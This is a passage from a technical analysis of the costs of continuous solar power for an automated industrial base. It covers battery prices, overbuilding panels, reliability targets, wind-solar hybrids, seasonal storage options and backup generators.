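This battery can supply 1 GW for fourteen hours, but charging it takes more power. At a round-trip efficiency of 90%, which pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds "anytime electricity" from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) gives as a current figure, the panels must supply 15.6 GWh for the battery to deliver 14 GWh. Over ten hours of daylight, charging power averages nearly 1.6 GW and could reach 2.5 GW around noon. To cover the 1.6 GWh lost each day, the base needs about 7% more panels.

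Fortunately, extra power capacity is cheap in a battery that lasts all night. NLR's *Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, splits the cost into a part that grows with every hour of storage and a part that depends only on power:

cost per kW = battery cost per kWh × hours + other costs per kW

Average prices from 2025 give a rough idea of each part. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) reports $124 per kWh for two-hour systems and $110 for four-hour systems, or $248 and $440 per kW. The two extra hours therefore cost $192, or $96 each, which leaves $56 per kW for everything else. On those figures, a fourteen-hour system costs $1,400 per kW, and raising its charging power from 1 GW to 2.5 GW adds only about 6%. (The averages come from different projects, so this is a sketch.)

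Batteries also lose capacity as they age. EPRI's *Understanding Usable Energy in Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2020) lists the main causes as the total energy that passes through the cells, deep discharges, and temperatures that are too high or too low. Owners usually replace the lost capacity by adding new cells every few years. If the 16.4 GWh battery lost 2% of its capacity a year, the base would have to add about 330 MWh of cells annually.

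NLR assumes a working life of 15 years, and pv magazine USA reports a design life of 20. A base of constant size would eventually have to replace 5–7% of its batteries every year. A fast-growing base would replace a much smaller share. If it doubled in size every year, half of its batteries would be less than a year old, and almost none would have reached the end of their lives.

### What batteries cost

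Published battery prices can differ by a factor of two or more because they describe different products.

| Product | What the price covers | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | One sealed lithium iron phosphate unit | $58 in 2026 |
| Stationary pack or rack | Cells with casing, wiring and monitoring electronics | $89 in 2026 |
| Complete system | Racks in containers, with cooling, inverters and software | $117 in 2025 |
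| Installed project | A complete system plus building work and grid connection | $125 to $140 in 2025 |

The cell and rack prices come from a survey that the research firm BloombergNEF published on 1 December 2026, as reported in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The installed costs come from two reports. *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, estimates $125 per kWh for projects outside China and the United States. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives about $140 per kWh for a four-hour battery.

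The December survey found that the average pack price, across vehicles and stationary storage, had risen 5% to $117 per kWh, only the second annual increase since the survey began in 2010. (The 2025 price of a complete storage system happens to be the same.) Stationary packs rose 23% to $89. The survey adjusts earlier prices for inflation, and EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the restated 2025 average as $111. The increases look larger against the original figures in BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), which were $108 on average and $70 for stationary packs.

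Joule Post attributes the rise to strong demand for storage in China, higher prices for materials such as lithium, Chinese tax changes and American tariffs. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its research on battery supply chains, told Kothari (*EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*) that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were already falling.

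Battery prices vary more by location than by year. In 2026, packs averaged $88 per kWh in China, up from $84 in the 2025 survey, and $145 in North America. The gap was wider for complete systems, which in 2025 cost $73 per kWh in China and $219 in the United States.

Much of that gap comes from tariffs, local-content rules and less efficient supply chains, none of which an automated base would necessarily face. If the base made its own batteries, the Chinese price would be a better guide to the physical effort of making them. The cheapest packs in the 2025 survey cost $50 per kWh, and the cheapest cells $36 (McKerracher 2025, *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*). Even those prices include wages and, unless the makers were selling at a loss, some profit.

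### Lithium iron phosphate, sodium-ion and flow batteries

Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is the standard choice for storing solar power overnight. It contains no nickel or cobalt. It stores less energy per kilogram than the nickel-based cells in many electric cars, but weight hardly matters for a stationary battery.

Sodium-ion batteries work in much the same way, but with sodium in place of lithium and aluminium foil where lithium cells need copper. Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026) reports the Chinese maker CATL's claim that its latest cell lasts more than 10,000 cycles, or 27 years of daily use, and stores 175 watt-hours per kilogram, which matches LFP.

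Price still holds back sodium-ion cells. In China they averaged $80 per kWh in 2026, 38% more than LFP cells, and in 2025 makers produced less than 1% as much sodium-ion capacity as lithium-ion. Interest grew during 2026 after Chinese lithium prices more than tripled in a year, but American producers said their sodium-ion cells still cost more than LFP (Huang 2026, *Soaring lithium prices and China's mass production*). An LFP battery contains roughly 0.6 kg of lithium carbonate per kWh, so lithium carbonate would have to cost about $35 more per kilogram to close the gap of $22 per kWh. Paying that premium could still make sense for a base with plenty of salt and little lithium.

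Flow batteries store energy in tanks of liquid and pump it through a stack of cells to charge or discharge it. The stack sets the power and the tanks set the energy, so adding hours of storage only takes bigger tanks and more liquid, which ought to suit long nights. In November 2026 the flow battery company CMBLU and a Californian utility announced a 10 MW, ten-hour (100 MWh) project, which Energy-Storage.news describes as the utility's first non-lithium battery. The 1 GW base would need to store about 140 times as much energy.

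Flow batteries usually waste more energy than lithium ones. At a round-trip efficiency of 70%, the base would need 20 GWh a day to charge them instead of 15.6 GWh, which would take another three-quarters of a gigawatt of solar panels. They have also generally cost more per kWh. LFP is therefore the default for a base built soon, with sodium-ion as a plausible substitute if lithium runs short.

### Why the same battery suits nights but not winters

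At $140 per kWh, 1 MWh of installed battery capacity costs $140,000. If the owner borrows that at 7% interest and repays it over 15 years, the payments are about $15,400 a year. NLR estimates upkeep, including new cells to replace lost capacity, at 4% of the capital cost, which adds $5,600 a year. The battery therefore costs about $21,000 a year, even if it is never used.

If the battery is used every day, it delivers 365 MWh a year at a fixed cost of $57 per MWh. Losses add about $7 per MWh, assuming solar power at $40 per MWh and NLR's round-trip efficiency of 85%, which brings the total close to $65.

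| Full discharges per year | Cost per MWh delivered |
|---|---|
| 365 (every night) | $65 |
| 200 | $112 |
| 52 (once a week) | $410 |
| 12 (once a month) | $1,750 |
| 1 (once a year) | $21,000 |

Monthly use spreads the same yearly payment over 12 MWh instead of 365 MWh, so the fixed cost per MWh is about thirty times as high. A battery that rarely runs also wears more slowly, which saves some upkeep, but with monthly use the repayments alone come to nearly $1,300 per MWh.

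The daily figure agrees with Ember's estimate of $65, although Ember assumes a lower price, a longer life and its own financing terms. BloombergNEF's global benchmark for 2025 was $78, according to TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009* (2026). American costs are far higher. The investment bank Lazard puts an unsubsidised four-hour battery at $210 to $292 per MWh, up from $115 to $254 a year earlier, after new trade restrictions limited access to cheap Chinese cells (Colthorpe, *Lazard*, 2026).

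Many batteries on public grids cycle less often than the base's would. Lu (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%*, reports that storage plants in most Chinese regions complete 150 to 250 cycles a year, against about 350 in the better regions. The base would need its battery every night, though shorter summer nights would leave part of the battery's capacity unused.

If storage supplies fourteen of every twenty-four hours of power at $65 per MWh, it adds about $38 to the average cost of each MWh the base uses. That nearly doubles the cost of solar power at $40, but an industry that makes things as valuable as chips and robots can afford it.

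The interest rate is more doubtful than the battery price. A rate of 7% may suit a company that borrows from investors, but in a base that doubles every year, the resources used to build a battery could instead have gone into machines that doubled in number within a year. A rate of 100% reflects that loss, and it raises the fixed cost of nightly storage from $57 to about $400 per MWh. It would raise the cost of solar panels at least as steeply, because the base has to build those in advance too. Fast growth therefore makes the whole power system expensive, not just storage.

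A battery that is charged and discharged only once a year is too expensive at any plausible interest rate. Batteries to hold the 1 GW base's winter deficit of about 1,000 GWh would cost around $140 billion, compared with about $2 billion for the night battery, and would take more than two years of the world's storage battery production at the 2026 rate. They would also deliver only a fifth as much energy each year as the night battery. For winter, the base needs a store that costs very little per kWh of capacity, such as a tank of fuel or perhaps cheap iron-air cells, even if it wastes half the energy put into it.

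## Building more panels than average demand needs, and the price of reliability

Designers of solar systems that supply constant power mostly avoid the need for a winter battery by installing extra panels. With enough of them, even a short or hazy day yields most of what the factories use, and operators throw away the surplus in good weather.

Several groups have recently calculated what this costs, and one developer is building a 1 GW plant on the same principle in Abu Dhabi. Their results are the best available test of premise 3, that making variable power continuous takes large amounts of storage and extra generation.

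### Firm power, reliability and the firming premium

Firm power is electricity delivered at a constant rate around the clock to a stated reliability target. The target is the share of a year's constant demand that the power system must meet:

reliability = electricity delivered in the year ÷ electricity that constant demand would use in the year

The 1 GW base would use 8,760 GWh a year if it ran continuously at full power. A 95% target requires the power system to deliver at least 8,322 GWh of this, so up to 438 GWh may go unmet. The target limits the total unmet energy over the year but not how long a single cut may last.

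Overbuilding means installing more panels or turbines than average demand needs and discarding the surplus in good weather. The 1 GW base needs 4.2 GW of panels to match its yearly demand, so with 5 GW it has overbuilt by about 20%.

The firming premium is the cost per MWh of firm power minus the cost per MWh of the panels' raw, variable output. It covers the batteries, the extra panels and the electricity that the base loses or discards.

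### Why discarding electricity can be cheaper than storing it

The base could avoid storing about 1,000 GWh for the winter by adding panels until an average December day yields the 24 GWh it uses. That takes 7.6 GW of panels, 3.4 GW more than the base needs to match its yearly demand. *24/7 renewables* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), assumes a global price of $658 per kW for solar plants in 2025. At that price the extra panels cost about $2.2 billion, less than a fiftieth of the $140 billion that winter batteries would cost.

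In June the larger solar field would generate about 58 GWh a day, and the base would discard more than half of it. Over the whole year, the base would discard about 45% of the field's output. If each MWh generated costs $40, each usable MWh would cost about $73, compared with around $21,000 per MWh from a battery that discharges once a year.

The extra panels are so much cheaper because they supply useful power on every short or hazy day from autumn to spring. *Firm Power Generation* (Perez and Remund, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, calls overbuilding "implicit storage" because it reduces the physical storage a system needs.

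Extra panels can't replace batteries altogether, because panels generate nothing at night and little under very thick cloud. The base needs both, and the cheapest mix depends on the weather and the price of each.

### The IRENA model and the Las Vegas case

Dardour and colleagues find that mix with an optimisation model, a program that searches for the cheapest design that satisfies a set of conditions. The model uses weather records to simulate the output of a solar plant at a particular place in every hour of 2019, assuming the panels turn to follow the sun. It then sets a constant demand equal to the plant's average output, so a 100 MW plant with a capacity factor of 20% has to supply 20 MW at all times.

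The program can add more panels of the same kind, and batteries that return 90% of the energy put into them. An imaginary generator with no fixed costs supplies whatever is missing, but for a 95% target it can supply at most 5% of the year's demand. The cost of firm power is the yearly cost of all the panels and batteries, divided by the electricity they deliver. Dardour and colleagues spread the purchase price over 20 years, at an interest rate of 5% above inflation for the United States and China and 7.5% for most developing countries.

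The main example is a hypothetical 100 MW plant in Las Vegas, where raw solar power costs $43.5 per MWh. Meeting a 95% target takes another 62 MW of panels and 592 MWh of batteries, which raises the cost to about $113 per MWh. The batteries account for about $40 of the $70 increase, and the extra panels account for the rest.

The size of the constant load follows from the cost assumptions. A plant that costs $978 per kW, the American figure in the model, must generate about 2,250 kWh a year per kW for its electricity to cost $43.5 per MWh. That is a capacity factor of 25.7%, so the load is 25.7 MW. Each kW of firm power therefore needs 6.3 kW of panels and 23 kWh of batteries. (The model specifies four-hour batteries, but their power rating is almost six times the load, so at 25.7 MW they last for most of a day. The high rating lets them absorb the midday surplus.)

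About 40% of the electricity these panels generate never reaches the user. The batteries lose a little of it, and the operators discard the rest.

Firming multiplies the cost of electricity by 2.6 in this example. For a base that makes its own equipment, that ratio is more useful than the price in dollars, because almost all of the cost is equipment. For each MWh, the base would have to build about 2.6 times as much equipment, by value, as it would if its factories could run only when the sun shone.

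### Why batteries alone stop helping at about 86%

Dardour and colleagues also calculated the cost in Las Vegas if the designer may add batteries but no extra panels. At 80% reliability, it stays below $80 per MWh. It climbs steeply beyond 85%, and they put a "battery wall" at about 86%, where further batteries become prohibitively expensive.

Without extra panels, the plant generates only as much in a year as the load uses. The first batteries store the midday surplus for the evening nearly every day. Once the batteries hold a full night's supply, most of the remaining shortfall comes on short winter days and in cloudy spells, when the panels generate less than the load uses in 24 hours. Those days have no surplus to store, so added batteries could cover the shortfall only with electricity saved weeks or months earlier, and each would discharge only a few times a year.

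Battery losses also limit how much of its demand the plant can meet, even with unlimited storage. If 60% of the electricity passes through batteries that return 90% of it, the plant can meet at most 94% of its demand.

Extra panels raise output on days when it falls short of demand. At the American monthly averages, 62% more panels would raise the 1 GW base's December supply from 13 to 21 GWh a day and cut the daily shortfall from 11 to 3 GWh.

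### What each extra percentage point costs

China has the cheapest firm solar power. Dardour and colleagues ran the model on 252 large Chinese solar plants that began operating in 2024. The second column of the table gives the lowest cost they found at each reliability target, and the third column is calculated from those figures.

| Reliability target | Lowest cost of firm power per MWh | Approximate cost of each MWh added since the row above | Unmet demand, in hours at full load |
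|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30 | n/a | 876 |
| 95% | $34 | $110 | 438 |
| 97% | $37 | $180 | 263 |
| 99% | $46 | $480 | 88 |

Going from 90% to 99% raises the average cost by only $16, but the last electricity added costs more than ten times the average. The third column is only a rough guide, because the cheapest plant at one target may not be the cheapest at the next. Still, it suggests that if another source can supply the missing hours for less than about $480 per MWh, the base should use it before adding panels and batteries to go from 97% to 99%.

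Firm power at 95% reliability cost $54 to $82 per MWh in 2025 at good solar and wind sites in several countries, and a Chinese site was the cheapest. Las Vegas is above this range, mainly because panels and batteries cost more in the United States. In IRENA's wider cost report, Dardour and Zamora (2026) put the best hybrid sites below $85 per MWh.

The McKinsey Global Institute's 2026 estimates are close to IRENA's. For a 250 MW solar plant at 95% reliability, McKinsey gives about $50 per MWh in China, $95 in Spain and $110 in the United States, compared with IRENA's $54, $91 and $113. Its figure for Brazil and India is $65, the bottom of IRENA's range for sunny sites outside those three countries. The agreement may partly reflect shared methods or data, since both organisations use the same target and the term "firming premium".

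The McKinsey Global Institute attributes about three-quarters of the cost gap between China and other countries to the firming premium, which is lower in China largely because batteries and loans are cheaper there. As with battery prices, the Chinese figures are probably the better guide for a base that makes its own equipment.

Some lower published prices aren't for firm power. Balkan Green Energy News' *solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* applies Ember's storage cost of $65 per MWh to half of a day's solar generation, which adds about $33 to each MWh generated. A plant built this way can supply power well into the night after a sunny day, but it has no extra panels for cloudy days or winter.

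### How much equipment a firm gigawatt needs

In *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here*, Ember calculated how much of a constant 1 GW supply a fixed design of 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries would provide in 12 cities, using weather from 2005 to 2023. The result was 99% for Muscat in Oman, 97% for Las Vegas and 62% for Birmingham in England. Mexico City and Johannesburg reached at least 95%, according to Carbon Brief.

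TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember* reports that 5 kW of panels per firm kW would be enough on an average Las Vegas day. The Las Vegas system includes a sixth kilowatt for worse days. Ember put its cost at $104 per MWh, compared with $41 for solar alone. That estimate used a 2024 battery price of $165 per kWh, which excluded installation and grid connection, but battery prices fell sharply the following year.

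The first gigawatt-scale plant of this kind is under construction at Al Dhafra in Abu Dhabi. Its developer, the state-owned energy company Masdar, intends to supply a constant 1 GW from 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries. Masdar broke ground in October 2025. On 13 July 2026 it announced that it had secured financing for the $6.1 billion project, which it expects to be running in 2027 (Masdar, 2026). The Chinese companies BYD and Sungrow are supplying the batteries. Norman (2026), in *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project*, thinks AI data centres are the likely customers, but nobody had announced a formal agreement to buy the power.

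Dardour and colleagues estimate that electricity from Al Dhafra will cost about $70 per MWh, based on a slightly lower construction cost of $5.94 billion. Masdar describes the output as continuous, without giving a percentage. The plant will feed a public grid, so other power stations can make up the difference if its batteries run out overnight, whereas an off-grid base would have to cut its load.

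The three designs are easiest to compare per kW of firm power.

| Design | Panels per firm kW | Batteries per firm kW | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRENA model, Las Vegas (Dardour and colleagues) | 6.3 kW | 23 kWh | 95% |
| Fixed design for 12 cities (Ember) | 6.0 kW | 17 kWh | 62% to 99%, depending on the city |
| Al Dhafra (Masdar) | 5.2 kW | 19 kWh | "Continuous", with no percentage |

The panel figures differ by about a fifth and the battery figures by about a third. A reasonable rule for a sunny site is 6 kW of panels and 20 kWh of batteries per firm kW. At IRENA's global prices for 2025, including its 30% discount for batteries that share a site with panels, 1 GW of firm power would cost $6.3 billion, close to what Al Dhafra is costing.

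In Las Vegas, the Ember design reaches 97% with fewer panels and a quarter less storage than the IRENA model needs for 95%. This difference is hard to explain, but the likely cause is the weather data. Ember reported results for average conditions over 19 years, and averaging can smooth out the bad spells that empty a battery, whereas IRENA used the actual sequence of hours in a single year. A cheaper mix of panels and storage can't be the reason, because Ember's design has less of both.

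Even so, the designs agree well enough to judge premise 3 for sunny places. Firm solar power there does take a lot of extra equipment, but this means about 50% more panels and less than a day of storage, rather than the six weeks of storage that would cover a whole winter. The premise is much stronger in a place like Birmingham, where the same equipment leaves more than a third of the year short of full power.

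### What a 95% target allows

A 95% target allows unmet demand equivalent to 438 hours a year without any power, and a 99% target allows 88. The cheapest design leaves unmet the demand that would cost most to supply, usually in the last hours of a night after a short or cloudy day, when the battery runs out before dawn. Several such nights may come in a row, so the shortfall isn't spread evenly through the year in short cuts.

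Ember's system would meet 99% of constant demand in Muscat over a year. On the cloudiest day, according to Carbon Brief, it would supply constant power for 18 hours. The other six hours are long enough to threaten a potline and far longer than a working fab can tolerate. An eight-hour power cut froze most of the pots at the Alba smelter in 2024. If the whole shortfall came in eight-hour cuts, a 95% system would have about 55 a year, a 99% system about 11, and a 99.9% system about one.

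How the operators ration power during a shortage matters at least as much as the yearly percentage. Suppose the 1 GW base has the Las Vegas design, and thick cloud cuts the panels to a fifth of their average output, or about 8 GWh a day. If the factories keep drawing 1 GW, a full battery runs out after about 32 hours. If the operators forecast the cloud and reduce the whole base to half power, which is roughly the holding power of fabs and smelters, the battery lasts about five days.

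If the operators took the entire 5% shortfall this way, the base would spend about 876 hours a year, or five weeks, at half power. A fab that makes nothing on holding power would lose 10% of its production time, plus restart time, but its equipment would survive. The method depends on good forecasts and on cutting demand while the battery is still nearly full. It fails if the cloud outlasts the battery, so the base needs a backup source for its holding power.

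Dardour and colleagues consider a target of 80% to 90% the best value for most commercial and industrial customers, and they expect data centres, hospitals and precision manufacturers to need dedicated backup. Ember's analysts, writing for Carbon Brief, suggest 60% to 90% in many cases, but think an off-grid data centre that values reliability over price might sensibly aim for 99.7%.

### Bad years and broken equipment

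Planners of an off-grid base should treat IRENA's percentages as optimistic, because they are based on only 2019 weather. The same equipment would deliver less in a cloudier year. Dardour and colleagues chose a single year to make sites comparable, and they recommend testing any real project against several years, including long spells of weak sun and wind.

Their measure of reliability also counts only energy and leaves out breakdowns. If a fault at the main substation cut off the base for two days, it would use up 48 of the 88 hours a year that a 99% target allows. The model includes no battery replacements during the plant's 20 years either. If a 23 GWh battery lost 2% of its capacity a year, it would hold about 19 GWh after a decade.

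Other assumptions also make firm power look more expensive than it needs to be. The model requires the same output every hour. Dardour and colleagues describe the resulting cost as an upper bound, since real power systems also draw on flexible demand, distant power stations and other fuels. An off-grid base can use some of these too, for instance by running some of its factories only when there is enough sunlight.

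The cost of reliability also depends heavily on the site. In a separate experiment, Dardour and colleagues gave solar projects across China and the United States identical costs and varied only the weather. The firming premium rose most closely with the energy shortfall during the year's worst spell and with the length of the longest lull. Beyond these two factors, average sunshine explained little. The worst week of the year should therefore guide the choice of site. Hyderabad in India is sunny for most of the year, but the monsoon would leave a solar-powered base there short of electricity in summer.

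### Mixing wind with sun

Wind can help during the worst spells because it may keep blowing on days when cloud dims the panels. Wind alone is usually harder to make reliable than solar, because a calm can last for days and adding turbines doesn't help during one. It is typically cheaper than solar only before the cost of making the supply reliable is included. At 95% reliability, Dardour and colleagues put the 2025 cost of wind power with batteries and extra turbines at $59 per MWh in Inner Mongolia and $110 at a site in the United States.

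Panels and turbines together do much better. Dardour and colleagues compared two ways of firming a wind farm for Elizabeth Bay, a windy site in Namibia. They paired batteries with either more turbines or solar panels.

| Reliability target | Batteries and more turbines | Batteries and solar panels | Saving per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $63 | $46 | $17 |
| 90% | $75 | $52 | $23 |
| 95% | $95 | $60 | $35 |

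The saving from panels grows with the reliability target because the last few percent of demand falls during calms, when panels can still generate power without wind. Raising the share of demand met from 90% to 95% costs about $455 per added MWh with turbines and about $200 with panels.

A base that starts with solar panels should expect to save less by adding wind than the Namibian example saves by adding panels. That example starts with wind alone, which leaves long gaps for the panels to fill. Its final cost of $60 per MWh is not far below the $65 at the cheapest sunny site outside China, which uses only panels and batteries. In a desert with few cloudy spells, turbines might hardly be worth the extra factories needed to make them.

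The combination matters more in cooler and cloudier regions. Perez and Remund collected studies of places including Switzerland, Canada and Italy, and concluded that solar and wind power with overbuilding can supply electricity all year at reasonable cost, even without seasonal storage. They add that limited fuel-burning backup can make the whole system cheaper. However, many of these studies cover entire countries or regions, where one place may be windy while another is calm, and some include existing hydroelectric plants.

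A base on a single site would have less varied weather. In the United Kingdom, days with both little wind and little sun make up only 2% of the year, according to an Ember analysis that Dardour and colleagues cite. That is still about seven days, and the battery would cope far better if they came one at a time than all in one week.

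## Covering cloudy weeks and winters: seasonal storage and backup generators

Covering a week with little wind or sun takes different equipment from covering a long, dim winter. Weather can cause a deep shortfall lasting several days at almost any site, and the 1 GW base would need at most 120 GWh to work through five days of it. The seasonal shortfall is shallower but lasts for months. It depends mainly on latitude, and at the American average it adds up to about 1,000 GWh.

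### How latitude sets the winter gap

Winter days are short and the sun stays low, so each square metre of ground gets less light. Geometry determines the size of this effect. The table gives the monthly average sunlight on a horizontal square metre above the atmosphere.

| Place | Latitude | December, kWh a day | June, kWh a day | June ÷ December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator | 0° | 9.9 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
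| Muscat, Oman | 24° N | 6.6 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Las Vegas | 36° N | 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Birmingham, England | 52° N | 1.7 | 11.4 | 6.7 |

At ground level the contrast in Birmingham is nearer ten to one, because clouds are thicker in winter and light from a low sun passes through more air. A kilowatt of panels there yields less than 1 kWh on an average December day. A base that relied on panels alone would need more than 24 GW of them to get through the month, compared with 7.6 GW at the American average.

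Near the tropics, tilting the panels removes most of the seasonal difference. By the same geometry, a panel in Muscat tilted 24° to the south would receive slightly more light in December than in June. The Al Dhafra plant in Abu Dhabi is at about the same latitude. A base built in a cloudless desert in this region has almost no seasonal gap, and a little overbuilding covers what remains. But it may need ore and water brought from far away, and there are still dust storms and the occasional overcast week.

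Extra panels help much less in cloudy weeks. If thick cloud cuts output to a fifth, a base would need five times its usual panels to run normally. Keeping a reserve makes more sense for a multi-day shortfall, and it can take several forms.

### Pumped water and compressed air

Pumped hydro is the oldest way to store electricity in bulk, with close to 200 GW installed worldwide. Pumps lift water from a low reservoir to a high one when power is plentiful, and the water runs back down through turbines when power is short. This recovers about 80% of the energy used for pumping.

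One cubic metre of water that falls 400 metres delivers about 1 kWh. A reserve of 120 GWh therefore takes 120 million cubic metres, enough to fill a lake 20 metres deep and six square kilometres in area, plus a second lake below to catch the water. This can be cheap at a good site. Snowy 2.0, under construction in the Australian mountains, will store 350 GWh, nearly three times what the base needs, on a budget of at least A$12 billion, or a little over US$20 per kWh. But the sunny deserts that suit panels rarely have the water, and in the hottest deserts evaporation lowers a lake by more than two metres every year.

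Compressed air needs far less water. A compressor pumps air into an underground cavern, usually dissolved out of a salt deposit, and the air later drives a turbine as it leaves. Compressing air heats it. Older plants discard that heat and burn gas to warm the air again as it expands, while newer ones store the heat and return it. One newer plant, at Yingcheng in China, reached full power in 2025 and can deliver 300 MW for five hours at about 70% efficiency. It cost roughly $180 per kWh of capacity, which is more than lithium batteries cost, and the base would need 80 such plants.

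### Iron-air batteries

An iron-air battery releases energy by rusting iron and stores it by reversing the reaction. Each cell holds an iron electrode and an air electrode in a water-based liquid. As the cell discharges, the iron turns to iron hydroxide and loses electrons, which flow through the external circuit to the air electrode. There they combine with water and oxygen from the air to make the hydroxide that reacts with the iron. Charging reverses the current, which turns the rust back into iron and releases the oxygen.

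The materials are cheap, but the battery is bulky and discharges slowly, over about 100 hours. Facilities Dive puts its round-trip efficiency at 40% to 50% and attributes part of the loss to hydrogen gas that escapes during discharge.

Its price is still uncertain. Form Energy (2026), the American company that makes these batteries, is aiming for $20 per kWh once it produces them at scale. LeVine reported an older estimate from Carnegie Mellon University that put the manufacturing cost at about $25. In an interview with Facilities Dive, Rahn said he thought a selling price of $50 would be competitive with lithium packs at around $100. None of these figures is a price that a customer is known to have paid for a working multi-gigawatt-hour system.

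Orders for iron-air batteries grew quickly in 2026. Blum (2026) reported in February that Google plans a data centre south of Minneapolis that will draw on wind, solar and an iron-air battery. The battery will supply 300 MW and hold 30 GWh, according to pv magazine USA's *Medium duration storage endures woes* (2026). The manufacturers' association NAM reports more than 80 GWh under agreement in *Form Energy Triples Commercial Sales and Scales Manufacturing to Meet Demand*. Form Energy's whole order book would therefore cover two-thirds of one base's five-day reserve, and some of those orders may never be built. Energy-Storage.news' *Form Energy signs 12GWh agreement to supply multi-day iron-air batteries* cautions that one large deal with a data-centre developer remains prospective until its first projects start, because other makers of non-lithium batteries have announced similar agreements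 with no visible results.

### Hydrogen and the fuels made from it

The remaining option is to make fuel from surplus electricity and burn it later. An electrolyser uses an electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, consuming about 52 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. Each kilogram releases 33 kWh of heat when burned. A simple turbine or a piston engine turns about 40% of that heat back into electricity, and a large plant that also recovers heat from the exhaust converts up to 60%. Overall, between a quarter and a third of the original electricity is recovered.

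Hydrogen takes up a lot of space, so the choice of container matters. Steel pressure tanks would cost perhaps $40 or more per kWh of electricity that the hydrogen can later produce, while a salt cavern costs a few dollars per kWh. Two caverns at the ACES Delta project in Utah have a combined capacity of about 300 GWh of hydrogen, which would yield 120 GWh of electricity at 40% efficiency, equal to the base's entire reserve. However, only some regions have suitable salt deposits.

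A base with no gas supply would also need generators that burn pure hydrogen, or it would have to turn the hydrogen into another fuel. Mitsubishi Power's new turbines come ready for a fuel mix with 30% hydrogen, and models that accept 50% are entering service, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Manufacturers normally measure such mixes by volume, and hydrogen carries less than a third as much energy per cubic metre as natural gas, so a 30% mix gets only about 11% of its energy from hydrogen.

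A chemical plant can make hydrogen easier to store by combining it with carbon dioxide to make methane or methanol, or with nitrogen from the air to make ammonia, though this extra step wastes more energy. Methanol is liquid at ordinary temperatures, and the 68 million litres needed for a 120 GWh reserve would fit in one large oil-storage tank. Making methanol uses about two units of electricity for each unit of energy in the fuel, and converting it back recovers roughly 20% of the original electricity. Companies are starting to build such fuel plants off the grid. In May 2026, ESS News' *Offgrid* listed an ammonia project in Jordan, with 550 MW of panels and a 500 MWh battery, that had won government approval but not yet its financing.

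| Store | Round-trip efficiency | Cost per kWh of electricity it can deliver | What the site needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped hydro | About 80% | $20 to $250 | Two reservoirs at different heights, and water | Mature |
| Compressed air | 60% to 70% | About $180 | A cavern | A few large plants |
| Iron-air | 40% to 50% | $20 (target) to $50 | Space | First deliveries |
| Hydrogen in a salt cavern | 25% to 35% | A few dollars, plus electrolysers and generators | Salt deposits | First large power projects |
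| Methanol in a tank | About 20% | Under $1, plus fuel plant and generators | Almost nothing | Each part exists, but rarely together |

Most of the costs and efficiencies outside the iron-air row are rough engineering estimates.

### Pricing a five-day reserve

To keep the base running at its full 1 GW for five days with no power from its panels, each option would have to deliver 120 GWh.

Lithium batteries at the installed price of $140 per kWh would cost $16.8 billion, more than two and a half times the $6.3 billion cost of 1 GW of firm solar power. Iron-air batteries would cost $6 billion at $50 per kWh, or $2.4 billion if Form Energy reaches its target.

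Nearly all the cost of a stored-fuel system is machinery. In *5 year waits and rising costs*, Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the American institute EPRI, puts the average price of a gas turbine at about $3,000 per kW, or $3 billion for 1 GW. Piston engines might cost $1 billion. The fuel tank adds only about $20 million. A fuel plant that refills the tank over a year, running only when the panels have a surplus, would need about 200 MW of electrical input and might cost $500 million.

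| Reserve of 120 GWh | Capital cost | Electricity needed to refill it | Electricity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium batteries | $16.8 billion | 133 GWh | 13 GWh |
| Iron-air batteries | $2.4 to $6 billion | 267 GWh | 147 GWh |
| Methanol and generators | $1.5 to $3.5 billion | 600 GWh | 480 GWh |

A base that has overbuilt its panels can tolerate the large losses from storing energy as fuel, because it can make the fuel with surplus electricity. Scaled up to 1 GW, the Las Vegas design from IRENA's model discards more than 5,000 GWh a year, and refilling the methanol tank once would use about an eighth of that. Efficiency matters much less in a reserve that the base empties once a year than in a battery that it uses every night.

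This changes if the base burns fuel often. Replacing the fuel burned for each MWh of generator output takes about 5 MWh. If the generators supplied 5% of the year's power, making their fuel would use about 2,200 GWh, which the surplus could still cover. At 15%, it would use about 6,600 GWh, and the base would need more panels to make the fuel.

### How large the generators have to be

A backup generator that runs for 5% of the year burns little fuel, but its owner still has to pay the full purchase price. Repaying a turbine that costs $3,000 per kW over 20 years at 7% interest costs about $280 per kW each year. Spread over 438 hours of use, that comes to $650 per MWh before fuel. IRENA's figures suggest that extra panels and batteries at the cheapest Chinese sites can raise reliability from 97% to 99% for about $480 per MWh. On cost alone, turbines at today's prices are therefore a poor way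 to fill such gaps. An engine at $1,000 per kW lowers the fixed cost to about $215 per MWh, so whether it is cheaper than extra panels and batteries depends on the price of fuel.

Backup capacity has to match the load it protects. If the base protects only holding power, about half of full load for fabs and smelters, 500 MW of generators is enough.

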